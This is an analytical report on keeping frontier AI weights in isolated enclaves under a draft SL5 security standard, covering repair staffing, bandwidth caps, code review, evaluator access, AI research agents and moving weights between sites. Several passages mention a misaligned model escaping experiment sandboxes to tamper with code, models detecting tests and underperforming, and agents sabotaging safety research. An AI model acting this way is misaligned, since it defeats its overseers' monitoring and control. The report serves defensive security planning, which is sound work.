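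Remote management also has to move inside the isolated zone. Servers contain a small separate computer, called a controller, that lets an administrator switch them on, change basic settings or install an operating system from a distance. Imbue's engineers used these controllers to work on every machine almost as though they were in the room. The controllers are too useful to remove from a cluster with thousands of servers, so the developer needs a management network inside the zone and has to protect it as carefully as the servers it controls.

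Software licences can also delay recovery. At Lablup's cluster, technicians once replaced hardware but nobody renewed the accelerator licences, so the repaired machines couldn't rejoin. Automatic retries then failed for hours because too few machines were available. The operators solved this with licences that can move between machines. On an isolated network, such licences have to work without contacting the vendor, and the developer should settle this in the purchase contract.

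### Repair staff and failed parts

Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3 per cent of machines break each week in a cluster with the newest hardware. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 machines if each holds eight, so about 375 would need attention every week. The interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training work out to a similar rate, 2.7 per cent a week, if each involved one machine. Many repairs are manual. Imbue's technicians fixed most accelerator errors by sliding a 200-pound server out of its rack, disconnecting the cables, and removing and reinserting the accelerators.

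The draft's escort rule also applies to vendors' technicians, and staff must log everything a visitor does. If each of the 375 repairs takes two hours, the work requires about 19 full-time technicians and, if none of them holds the top vetting level, the same number of escorts. Vetting the regular technicians would be cheaper than paying highly trusted employees to watch them. Because cameras and wireless devices are banned, a technician can't photograph a damaged connector or call the manufacturer from beside the rack. Manuals, tools and diagnostic equipment must already be inside.

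Developers can do much of the difficult repair work before any weights arrive. About 10 per cent of Imbue's machines initially failed to start, and around a quarter needed their internal cables reseated. A small group of Imbue's machines later broke repeatedly. Lablup saw the same pattern, with three of its 63 machines accounting for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a large job. A month of intensive testing with harmless data would expose many of these machines while vendors can still visit and take parts away. The developer then has to inspect the hardware for tampering before closing the enclave.

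Spare machines let a run continue while broken ones are repaired. ByteDance works out how many machines are likely to fail at the same time and keeps enough tested spares for 99 per cent of cases, which came to only four for a job on 1,024 machines. Four is enough only if operators can refill the pool quickly. An isolated site needs more spares because replacement parts wait for inspection, which may include X-rays and electrical tests. If inspection takes two weeks and 3 per cent of machines break each week, up to 6 per cent of the cluster could be waiting for parts. The real figure would be lower, since many repairs need no new part and the developer can inspect common parts in advance.

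Manufacturers usually want a broken accelerator back before they replace it under warranty, but anything that leaves the cluster might carry data. Version 0.1 of the standard has no rules for maintenance or disposal, though Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on existing government baselines.

The size of a part's permanent memory is a reasonable guide to the risk of returning it. A failed drive may hold terabytes, so the developer should destroy it even if its contents were encrypted, because an intruder could have written readable data to it. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but the card also has a small permanent memory for firmware. If this holds 16 megabytes, a thief would need more than 60,000 returned cards to carry out a terabyte. But one card can hold an encryption key or a description of a training method. A developer that worries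 only about weights could remove or overwrite the permanent memory and return the card, but one that also wants to protect its research should keep the card.

Keeping failed cards instead of returning them under warranty is affordable. If 2 per cent of 100,000 accelerators fail permanently each year and a replacement costs an assumed $30,000, giving up the warranty costs $60 million a year. That is around 3 per cent of the value of the cluster's computing time, which at $2 an hour per accelerator is about $1.75 billion a year. The developer also loses the manufacturer's laboratory analysis of the failure, which might have shown that a whole batch was defective.

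### AI-written code and the load on reviewers

AI models can write code much faster than people can read it. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day contributes 4,500 with AI help. A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to review a day of that engineer's code.

Experimental code can stay in the wider network, where it doesn't need full human review, so the load on the signing office depends on how often the training program and its dependencies change. If those changes total 500 lines a day, two people reading independently can review them in less than two hours. A developer that lets AI rewrite large parts of the training program every day would quickly produce more code than they could review.

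AI can also make each review easier by writing tests, reproducing crashes, explaining every changed line and searching for security holes before a person looks at the code. Reviewers can ask for the smallest change that fixes the bug and leave cleanup for later. But approval from a second copy of the model that wrote the code is weak evidence, because both copies may have the same blind spots, or the same hidden aim if training has gone wrong. For code that will handle the weights, the developer should have a different model check the work, and only people who have read the change should sign off on it.

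## Inspecting checkpoints and running research experiments

Unlike importing code and data, inspecting a model mostly means getting information out of the cluster. During a run, staff want to know whether the model is still learning, what it can do and whether something has gone wrong. They can answer most of these questions from small summaries. Some research requires the weights themselves, and isolation changes that research the most.

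### What staff look at during a run

Engineers look most often at the loss curve, a graph of the model's prediction error over time. In a healthy pretraining run, it drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A bad batch of data, a faulty machine or a learning rate that is too high can cause a sudden jump, but the curve often recovers without intervention. Recording the loss as a four-byte number every ten seconds produces only 3 megabytes of data over 90 days.

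The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of particular abilities. Software measures those by loading a checkpoint and giving it a fixed set of test questions. Right-or-wrong results for 50,000 questions take up 6 kilobytes, but the full answers can take up a gigabyte. Staff need to read some of the answers, because a broken scoring program can also produce a low score. A sample of one answer in a hundred is usually enough to detect this.

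Programming tests are harder to run because the programs the model writes are unsigned. They can't run inside a weight enclave, so they have to cross into the wider isolated network. Sending 10,000 programs of 2,000 tokens each over a 250-kilobit-per-second link takes 23 minutes.

Interpretability researchers work with activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token, which take up far more space than text. A model with 100 layers and 16,000 numbers per layer produces 3.2 megabytes of activations per token. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a short list of recognisable features, such as "French text" or "a bug in this line". With a hundred active features per token, the list for one layer is several thousand times smaller than the activations for the whole model.

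The table uses these assumptions, a model of a trillion weights, and test answers of 10,000 tokens each.

| Output | Size | Time at 250 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong results for 50,000 questions | 6 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds |
| Features in one layer for a typical answer | 0.5 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| Loss curve for 90 days | 3 megabytes | Under 2 minutes |
| Full answers to 50,000 questions | 1.1 gigabytes | 9 hours |
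| All activations for a typical answer | 3.5 gigabytes | 31 hours |
| Sparse autoencoder with a million features | 64 gigabytes | 24 days |
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 2 years |
| Full checkpoint with training state | 14 terabytes | 14 years |

Staff also compare variants, such as two checkpoints trained on different mixtures of data. Reporting only their average scores can hide small differences. If each variant answers 1,000 questions and gets about 70 per cent right, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is too large to detect a one-point improvement. If the enclave also reports which questions each variant got right, which adds one bit per question, and the variants disagree on a tenth of them, the standard error falls to one point. Getting the same precision from averages alone would take four times as many questions.

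Sometimes the evidence suggests that engineers should roll back to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training since then. On 100,000 accelerators, at the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, discarding a day of training costs $4.8 million. The team can use the loss curve and test scores alone to decide whether to roll back, so the checkpoint never has to leave the enclave. For sudden failures, a signed program can apply a rule the team agreed on beforehand, such as rolling back if the loss stays above a threshold for a set number of steps.

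Slow failures need more investigation. In reinforcement learning, a model may begin to exploit a flaw in its scoring program days before anyone notices. With 30 daily checkpoints, engineers can test the middle one, rule out the half in which the behaviour can't have begun, and repeat. They need five tests to find the day it began, provided it then persisted. Keeping 30 daily and 24 hourly checkpoints takes about 760 terabytes of storage inside the enclave, a small amount for a large cluster.

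### Which work needs the weights

Covered models stay inside the enclave, but Thiergart and colleagues want the boundary to allow API access, so that a program outside can send a model a request and receive its answer. Researchers outside could then run a model without working directly on its weights.

| Access | Suitable work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | Watching the loss, comparing scores, deciding on a rollback | A summary can hide the fault |
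| Query interface | Tests of ability and safety, jailbreak attempts, synthetic data, help with code | Shows behaviour but not its causes |
| Smaller or less sensitive models outside the enclave | Comparing architectures, data mixtures and learning rates; developing research tools | Findings may not carry over to the large model |
| Signed tools inside the enclave | Fine-tuning, reading and altering activations, training sparse autoencoders | Every new tool needs review |

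A query interface should return probabilities for only the most likely next tokens, although some research methods use the probability of every possible one. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the full list takes up 262 kilobytes for each token of text, which takes eight seconds to send over the 250-kilobit link. Full lists also make it easier to train an imitation of the model, and an attacker with enough of them can work out much of the model's final layer. The 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities take up under 100 bytes and serve most purposes.

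For experiments on how to train, the best substitute for a full-size model is a smaller one. Pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth of the compute. Developers already test ideas this way on connected clusters, training several small models of increasing size and extrapolating the trend. Most of this work can move to the wider network almost unchanged.

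Experimenting on small models fails when the behaviour of interest appears only in a strong model. A small model may never find the loophole in a scoring program that a large one exploits, and it may not recognise that it is being tested. Safety research depends heavily on such cases, and a team that studies them only on weaker models could develop a fix that works on those models but fails on the strong one.

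Much interpretability work can use a signed toolbox, a fixed set of operations that would run an input, list the strongest features in a chosen layer, suppress one of them and show how the answer changes. Researchers could combine these operations from a terminal in the wider network. RAND feared that functions like these could leak the weights piece by piece, but that would take two years over the 250-kilobit link.

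A fixed set of tools suits familiar questions better than new ones. Interpretability research is exploratory, and a researcher may look at a graph, change one line and run the program again dozens of times a day. If every changed line needs a signature and signing takes two hours, the researcher gets about four attempts a day. Researchers can work out most of a new method on a smaller model and submit only the finished version for signing. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether their checks on the order of approved operations are feasible for interpretability.

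The remaining experiments need both new code and the frontier model. A developer could run them in a small disconnected room like RAND's at SL3, where approved people may run any code on the weights. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding, so the developer would need an exception. With no data link out of the room, the main risk would be the people and objects that leave it. The exception seems worth considering for safety research, where a slow cycle of experiments could leave a dangerous fault undiscovered.

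### Confined experiments in the wider network

For automated research, the draft standard separates the model that designs an experiment from the machine that runs it. The covered model stays in the enclave and writes the experiment's code, which crosses the capped link into the wider isolated network. The code runs there on a physical or virtual machine with limited privileges, and does not need a full review first. The results return to the enclave over the uncapped inbound path, and the model designs its next experiment.

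A typical experiment might be a 20,000-token program that trains a small language model with a new learning-rate schedule. The program crosses the link in 1.4 seconds, and the run might then produce ten gigabytes of logs, all inbound traffic. The arrangement works well because experiments usually produce much more data than is needed to describe them.

The confinement has to hold against code that a very capable model wrote. Code that escapes a virtual machine still won't reach the weights of a covered model, but it may reach other experiments, the outputs of covered models and the workstations of engineers who write software for the enclave. An attacker or a misaligned model could then tamper with a program before it goes to reviewers. Separate physical machines, which operators wipe after each experiment, give stronger protection than virtual ones but take longer to prepare. Operators might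 sensibly use virtual machines for short tests on weak models and physical ones for anything long, unusual or written without human involvement.

Outside these confined machines, Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to run only authorised software, but to balance this principle against the speed of development. This leaves much to the developer's judgement. A strict developer might allow only approved packages on researchers' workstations, while a lax one could end up with a wider network little safer inside than an ordinary office's.

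The layout also splits the accelerators into two pools. Those in the enclave need special security features and shielded racks, while those in the wider network run small models and confined experiments. A connected developer can shift machines from research to training overnight. With this layout, staff would have to wipe an accelerator that has held covered weights before using it elsewhere, and might have to move it physically. A developer using the layout therefore has to guess months ahead how much of its research will need the frontier model.

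### Working in secure rooms

A researcher can work on the SL5 Network from a city office, but only inside a Red Zone. In practice this ends remote work for anyone who needs the network. An engineer at home can't check the loss curve, and the draft allows no outside connection that could send even a short alert to a phone. Whoever is on duty has to leave the secure room to call the engineer.

Someone has to be on duty at all hours, and the two-person rule doubles the staff needed. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. The rule is easier to meet during the day, because a busy room nearly always has two authorised people in it. A researcher who wants to test an idea at midnight has to find a colleague or join the night shift.

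Taken literally, the ban on wireless devices and microphones rules out ordinary telephones and headsets, so a researcher in San Francisco couldn't speak to a technician at the data centre without leaving the room. Typed messages over the wider network would still work. Staff would search the web and use outside email on separate machines elsewhere in the building, although a model running inside the network could answer many questions they now look up. The developer would also need a policy for hearing aids and insulin pumps, many of which are wireless.

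Vetting affects employees' lives more than the rooms do. For the top level, which allows unescorted entry, Thiergart and colleagues require a disclosure form modelled on the American government's security-clearance questionnaire, interviews with the employee and referees, and a fresh check every 13 months. These employees must also report foreign contacts, give notice of travel, and accept restrictions on second jobs and on what they do after leaving. The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't American citizens, which matters because many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. It also leaves open whether close monitoring is legal in California, where it places its example of a remote office.

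The draft sets no ratio of escorts to visitors for people below the top level. If one escort could watch five people, a team of 200 such researchers would need 40 escorts on every shift. Vetting most of them to the top level would avoid this, but it would make that level less selective and let many more people enter alone. A developer could reduce the number of escorts needed by moving people who only need to write papers, plan projects or study public models out of the secure rooms.

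*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a set of suggestions for a developer's chief information security officer, recommends giving staff a basic form of restricted weight access before security becomes critical and listening to complaints such as "too much friction!". The staff then return to their usual methods while the security team improves the design. Waiting would hurt productivity more, because engineers would have to use whatever the team could put together quickly. The document also suggests opening a trial office for employees who like to work from home. MATS lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap among the projects for which the SL5 Task Force is recruiting.

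### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need some of the same access as staff, but they also need independence from the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, had unusually deep access in a pilot exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they produce before answering). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored these models.

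METR then spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR's own list of what Anthropic provided, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model.

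Almost all of this material is numbers, documents and conversations, so an outbound limit would hardly affect it. Even ten thousand transcripts with 50,000 tokens of raw reasoning each would leave an enclave in about nine hours at 250 kilobits per second. A developer that normally strips out reasoning to save bandwidth could therefore keep it for evaluators, who would read it at a terminal in the wider network.

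Confidentiality was a bigger obstacle, even without an isolated network. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An isolated network would give the company more control, because the company would vet evaluators, decide who enters the secure room and check every page that leaves. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Evaluators would need at least that protection on an isolated network.

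Evaluators who see confidential documents can still reach an independent judgement. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

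Some evaluations need more than documents and a query interface. A model that detects a test may perform below its ability or behave better than usual. Evaluators can look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task, and they can search its activations for signs that it has detected the test. An isolated developer could offer both as services inside the enclave. Evaluators would send in their examples and then query a copy of the model fine-tuned on them, whose weights would never leave the enclave. But they would have to trust or check the developer's signed tools, since a faulty tool could make a model look safer than it is.

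Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This would suit an isolated network, because vetting a few people for a long stay takes less effort than escorting a new team for every test. But resident evaluators could grow close to the staff whose work they check, and restrictions on what they do after leaving might discourage good candidates. The developer could partly address this by letting an outside body choose the evaluators and set their terms, and by refusing someone only on specific security grounds.

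The developer's own safety researchers avoid the confidentiality problem but compete for space in the enclave. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The company called this conservative because work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. If safety teams need covered weights more often than other researchers, they need a larger share of the enclave than of computing overall.

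### AI agents as researchers

Automated research removes some of these difficulties, because an AI agent doesn't need a secure room, an escort or a colleague present for late-night work. If the model runs in the enclave and the network holds copies of the papers and code libraries the agent uses, the agent can work without the internet. The more decisions it can make inside the enclave, the fewer results have to leave for a person to read.

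AI already does much of this work on a connected network. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1 per cent in March, on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. If Anthropic had done this research on an isolated cluster, it would therefore still have had to get results to people for nearly all of it.

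The need for people may shrink as the models' judgement improves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of choosing what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. At 64 per cent agreement, an agent left alone for ten such decisions would almost certainly depart from the human's choice at least once, and someone would have to check whether the change was an improvement.

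Agents also increase the amount of work that has to cross the boundary. Around 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and about 300 writing continuously would fill the 250-kilobit link. The link would be much less of a constraint if agents sent out whole experiments instead of individual commands. At 20,000 tokens per experiment, it could carry about 63,000 experiments a day, or roughly two for each agent.

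People couldn't read the results at that pace. Spending two minutes on each of the day's 63,000 summaries would take more than 260 people working eight hours. AI agents would have to discard nearly all of the summaries and send people only the most promising, perhaps one in a thousand. If each of the remaining 63 led to a code change for the enclave, and two reviewers spent an hour each on it, reviewing and signing the changes would take about 16 full-time reviewers. Hiring that many is affordable, but the approach depends on the agents choosing well which experiments to discard.

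The Next Web reported in June that code review was already a bottleneck on Anthropic's connected network. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Confining experiments would reduce the amount of code to review, because most research code would never need a signature. The remaining code would face a stricter review than it does now.

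Checking what agents do is easier to automate than checking whether their research is right. Anthropic screens every action on its platform before it happens. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to KSL. Eleven people working full time could review all of the roughly 21,000 blocked actions at five minutes each. A similar system could run inside an isolated network, but it would be less useful against an agent that does permitted work badly on purpose. Anthropic's February risk report lists this kind of sabotage of safety research among the ways a model could cause harm, and rates the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible.

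A developer has a strong incentive to make isolation work for agents. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's agents could use a connected network, and an isolated one would add at least two possible bottlenecks, the outbound link and the people who sign code.

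## Moving weights between sites

An outbound limit is practical only if the weights rarely have to leave the cluster. On connected networks, developers often move whole models or updates of similar size. They do this to train one model in several data centres, to send fresh weights to the machines that produce rollouts, and to copy a finished model to the clusters that serve customers.

### The one-facility rule

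Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard requires each weight enclave to sit in a single physical facility. A developer may build enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly over a network. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft seems to let an enclave extend into a neighbouring building, because it requires cables between buildings to run through a protected distribution system, such as a hardened conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. A large campus might therefore count as one facility, but two campuses in different states would not.

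Sending a 2-terabyte update, the size of a trillion-weight model, from one enclave to another would take about two years at the limit of 250 kilobits per second. A courier could deliver it the same day if the sites are a few hours apart, because the update fits on one hard drive that takes a little over two hours to fill and the same to read. One such delivery a day averages 185 megabits per second, about 740 times the limit.

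Couriers are slow. Two sites sharing a training run normally exchange updates every few seconds, so a daily delivery would replace thousands of exchanges. Couriers also add security risks. With daily deliveries, a vehicle would carry a complete model 365 times a year, and any of the drives could bring malicious code into the receiving enclave. The developer can encrypt each drive and send the key separately, but still has to trust the people who load and unload it.

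RAND's cap of 50 gigabytes a month would rule out daily deliveries altogether, because a single 2-terabyte drive would use up 40 months' allowance.

### Training one model in several data centres

Developers spread a run over several sites when no single site has enough power or accelerators. In the usual method, called data-parallel training, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes different data. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a proposed change to every weight, and the groups average their gradients before taking the next step. The gradient is about as large as the model, or about 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. If a step takes ten seconds, sending the gradient every step requires 1.6 terabits per second.

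Google's DiLoCo method reduces this traffic by letting the sites work alone for longer. Each site, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for H steps. The learners then compare their current weights with the weights they all started from:

Δ = average over all learners of (starting weights − current weights)

An outer optimiser treats Δ as a single large gradient and carries over part of the previous changes, which works better than simply averaging the copies. Every learner then restarts from the result. This divides the total traffic by H, but all of it still arrives at once. A later version splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times, so the traffic is steadier.

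In both versions, a slow or broken site holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. A central program collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged fragment. The learners keep training in the meantime.

The Google team compared this method with ordinary data-parallel training on models of up to 9 billion weights, using eight learners. The results were about equal at every size. In the longest test, a 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks, against 70.1 per cent for ordinary training, and needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also lost less time to failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average,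 the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could drop failed machines and continue.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a larger test trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over real long-distance links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training, and the model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but a trillion-weight model is more than 80 times larger, so they don't settle whether the method works at the frontier.

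If the same saving applied to the trillion-weight example, the required bandwidth would fall from 1.6 terabits to about 7 gigabits per second. A connected developer could easily rent such a link. But the link would still be about 27,000 times faster than a limit of 250 kilobits per second allows, and a thief who controlled it could copy the model in less than 40 minutes.

The one-facility rule also prevents a developer from using idle machines at other sites. When Douillard and colleagues expanded a small run from four learners to 16 for part of its training, it finished in 62 per cent of the original time. An isolated developer could add only machines already in the same enclave.

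Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a prototype that three American weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained together on separate supercomputers. At the end of each epoch, normally one full pass through the training data, software exchanged the three sets of weights and averaged them. The laboratories opened remote access for this after signing an agreement on how to handle the data and transfer the weights. They wanted to keep their datasets apart and were willing to share weights with each other, whereas a frontier developer mainly wants to protect the weights. The project shows that secretive organisations can agree to train together, but it doesn't show how to do so without a network.

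### Whether a daily exchange could work

The learners in Google's 2026 experiments synchronised each fragment every 24 steps, or every four minutes at ten seconds a step. A daily courier would stretch that interval to 8,640 steps, which is 360 times as long. Over a 90-day run, the learners would merge their work 90 times instead of 32,400. Earlier DiLoCo experiments went 500 steps between exchanges, but a day is still about 17 times as long as that interval, and those experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights.

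The copies of the model drift apart between merges because each is trained on different data. Averaging works while the copies remain similar, but averaging copies that have drifted too far apart can produce a model worse than any of them.

Travel time is a separate problem because a courier brings the merged weights back hours later. Google's learners received each merged fragment two steps after sending their own, and kept training in between. If the accelerators wait six hours for each courier exchange, they lose a quarter of the day. If they keep training, they have to combine their latest weights with a result that is thousands of steps old.

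Daily merging would be a poor basis for a large pretraining run because no published test comes close to it, though the evidence doesn't rule it out. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. The one possibility they offer, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with gradients exchanged daily on physical media. That is more plausible than daily merging in pretraining, because reinforcement learning usually changes the weights much less.

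A safer redesign would give each site a different job. One enclave could pretrain the next model while another does reinforcement learning on the current one. The weights would then move only when a model passes from one stage to the next, which takes a few courier trips per model. However, each run could be no larger than its own site can power.

### Fresh weights for rollouts

Reinforcement learning usually uses two groups of accelerators. One group updates the model's weights, and the other uses a copy of them to produce rollouts. Training on rollouts from an outdated copy can be unstable, so developers refresh the copies often.

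Moving weights is mostly an engineering problem when the training and inference machines are at one site. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer and inference machines in separate pools, joined by a fast internal connection. The trainer sends the full weights to every copy of the model, and the system pauses any rollout step in progress during the update. No single step therefore mixes two versions of the weights, although a whole rollout can span several. This entire process could take place inside an enclave.

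Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model with 1.04 trillion weights, trained on accelerators in three regions. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the weights to shared cloud storage. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe, run by Fireworks AI, downloaded the changes and rebuilt the new weights. Each update was "a handful of gigabytes". Cursor divided the upload among all its training machines to use the cluster's entire outbound bandwidth, and an outbound limit would block this kind of traffic.

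The updates are so small because of rounding. Many models store weights in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The trainer holds a more precise copy, but a single step of reinforcement learning usually changes a weight by too little to alter the rounded number. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses this to send only the changed weights, with no loss of accuracy. With a similar method, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduced the size of updates by a factor of 32 to 54, and by up to about 100 after further compression.

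| Transfer, for a trillion-weight model | Size | Usual frequency | Time at 250 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update between training sites | 2 terabytes | Every few seconds | 2 years |
| One of 24 fragments | 83 gigabytes | Every few seconds | 31 days |
| Rollout update, compressed 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | Every training step | 7 days |
| Rollout update of 5 gigabytes | 5 gigabytes | Every training step | 44 hours |
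| New model for a serving cluster | 2 terabytes | Every release | 2 years |

Even the smallest of these updates is too large for the limit. If a step of reinforcement learning takes five minutes, sending 5 gigabytes per step requires 133 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief could copy the whole model in 33 hours. The updates are also worth stealing, because someone with an old copy of the model can use them to bring it up to date.

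The obvious solution is to put the inference machines in the same enclave as the trainer. The task environments can stay outside because they never handle the weights. Cursor already ran its environments as a separate service, on virtual machines that exchanged commands and results with the model. The developer loses the use of spare accelerators in other regions and needs a larger site, but training doesn't have to change. Sending weights to remote machines by daily courier would be much worse. If each training step takes five minutes, those machines would fall up to 288 updates behind between deliveries, not counting travel time.

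### Encrypted links between sites

The ban on connecting enclaves rests partly on doubt about encryption. The wider SL5 Network does use long-distance links, and the draft requires at least two inline encryptors in series on each link. These devices sit at the edge of a facility, where they encrypt everything going out and decrypt everything coming in. The two must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. This requirement follows the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

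Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link from a state. They say new evidence may change their requirements. If such links prove secure enough, a developer could perhaps train across two enclaves with a method like DiLoCo. If they don't, the links to remote offices would be insecure too, and those carry research ideas and model outputs, though not weights.

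Strong encryption would stop someone who taps the cable from reading the traffic, but not someone who has taken over the encryptors or the machines at the far end. A fast link between enclaves would also defeat the purpose of the cap.

The question became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better software can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several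 years earlier than planned.

An encryptor typically uses two kinds of cryptography. Public-key methods let the two ends agree on a secret key, and a faster symmetric cipher then encrypts the traffic with it. The post-quantum standards replace public-key methods, so the advice to switch suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods. Symmetric ciphers have had a smaller setback. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports a new attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but the attack works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use.

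There is some doubt about the newer standards too. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a separate Anthropic result weakened the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the method offers no practical way to break them, but it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The joint statement describes the two sets of findings as unrelated.

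An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting such traffic. The agency also warns that owners may never manage to secure some of the equipment now on sale. Delayed decryption threatens weights for less time than diplomatic secrets, because a model loses much of its value within a year or two. But a state that already knew of a weakness in the encryption could read a recorded update immediately. A developer should therefore buy encryptors whose algorithms it can replace.

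Couriers can carry secret keys instead of weights. If they deliver a fresh set to two sites every month, the sites' encryptors don't need public-key methods to establish a shared key. Encrypted drives don't need those methods either when the key travels separately, so the December findings probably matter less for drives than for network links.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI has already delivered a model's weights by hand. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, describes an OpenAI representative arriving that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then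 one of the company's best models.

According to Keating, Venado first ran o3 for general science and moved to the secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that o3 was running on that network. Three weapons laboratories share Venado, which has 2,560 NVIDIA superchips. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and a staff member told Keating they were surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model.

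The delivery shows that a developer can physically move frontier weights and that a model can be useful on a network cut off from the internet. It is a weaker precedent for training. The laboratory could run OpenAI's finished model for months without an update, but training across sites would need a delivery every day. Isolated copies also age quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's announcement, so the model on Venado was already a generation behind.

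### Serving a model trained in isolation

Copying a finished model to serving clusters is the easiest of these transfers to do by hand. A developer with ten serving sites and a new version every month would need 120 drives a year, and a day's delay would hardly matter to customers.

Weights are harder to protect after delivery, because the developer can neither isolate a public serving cluster nor cap it strictly, and a thief will try the least protected copy. If a developer trains a model for three months, tests it for two and serves it for a year, the enclave is the model's main protection for only five of those 17 months. RAND accepted this when it exempted weights in production use from isolation at SL5.

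Isolation is therefore most valuable for models that the developer doesn't serve. A developer could keep its strongest model for internal research and sell access to a smaller one trained on the strong model's outputs. The developer could more easily afford this if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, internal research accounts for more of a model's value. Governments and some large companies could receive the strong model on their own isolated networks, as Los Alamos did, but ordinary customers couldn't.

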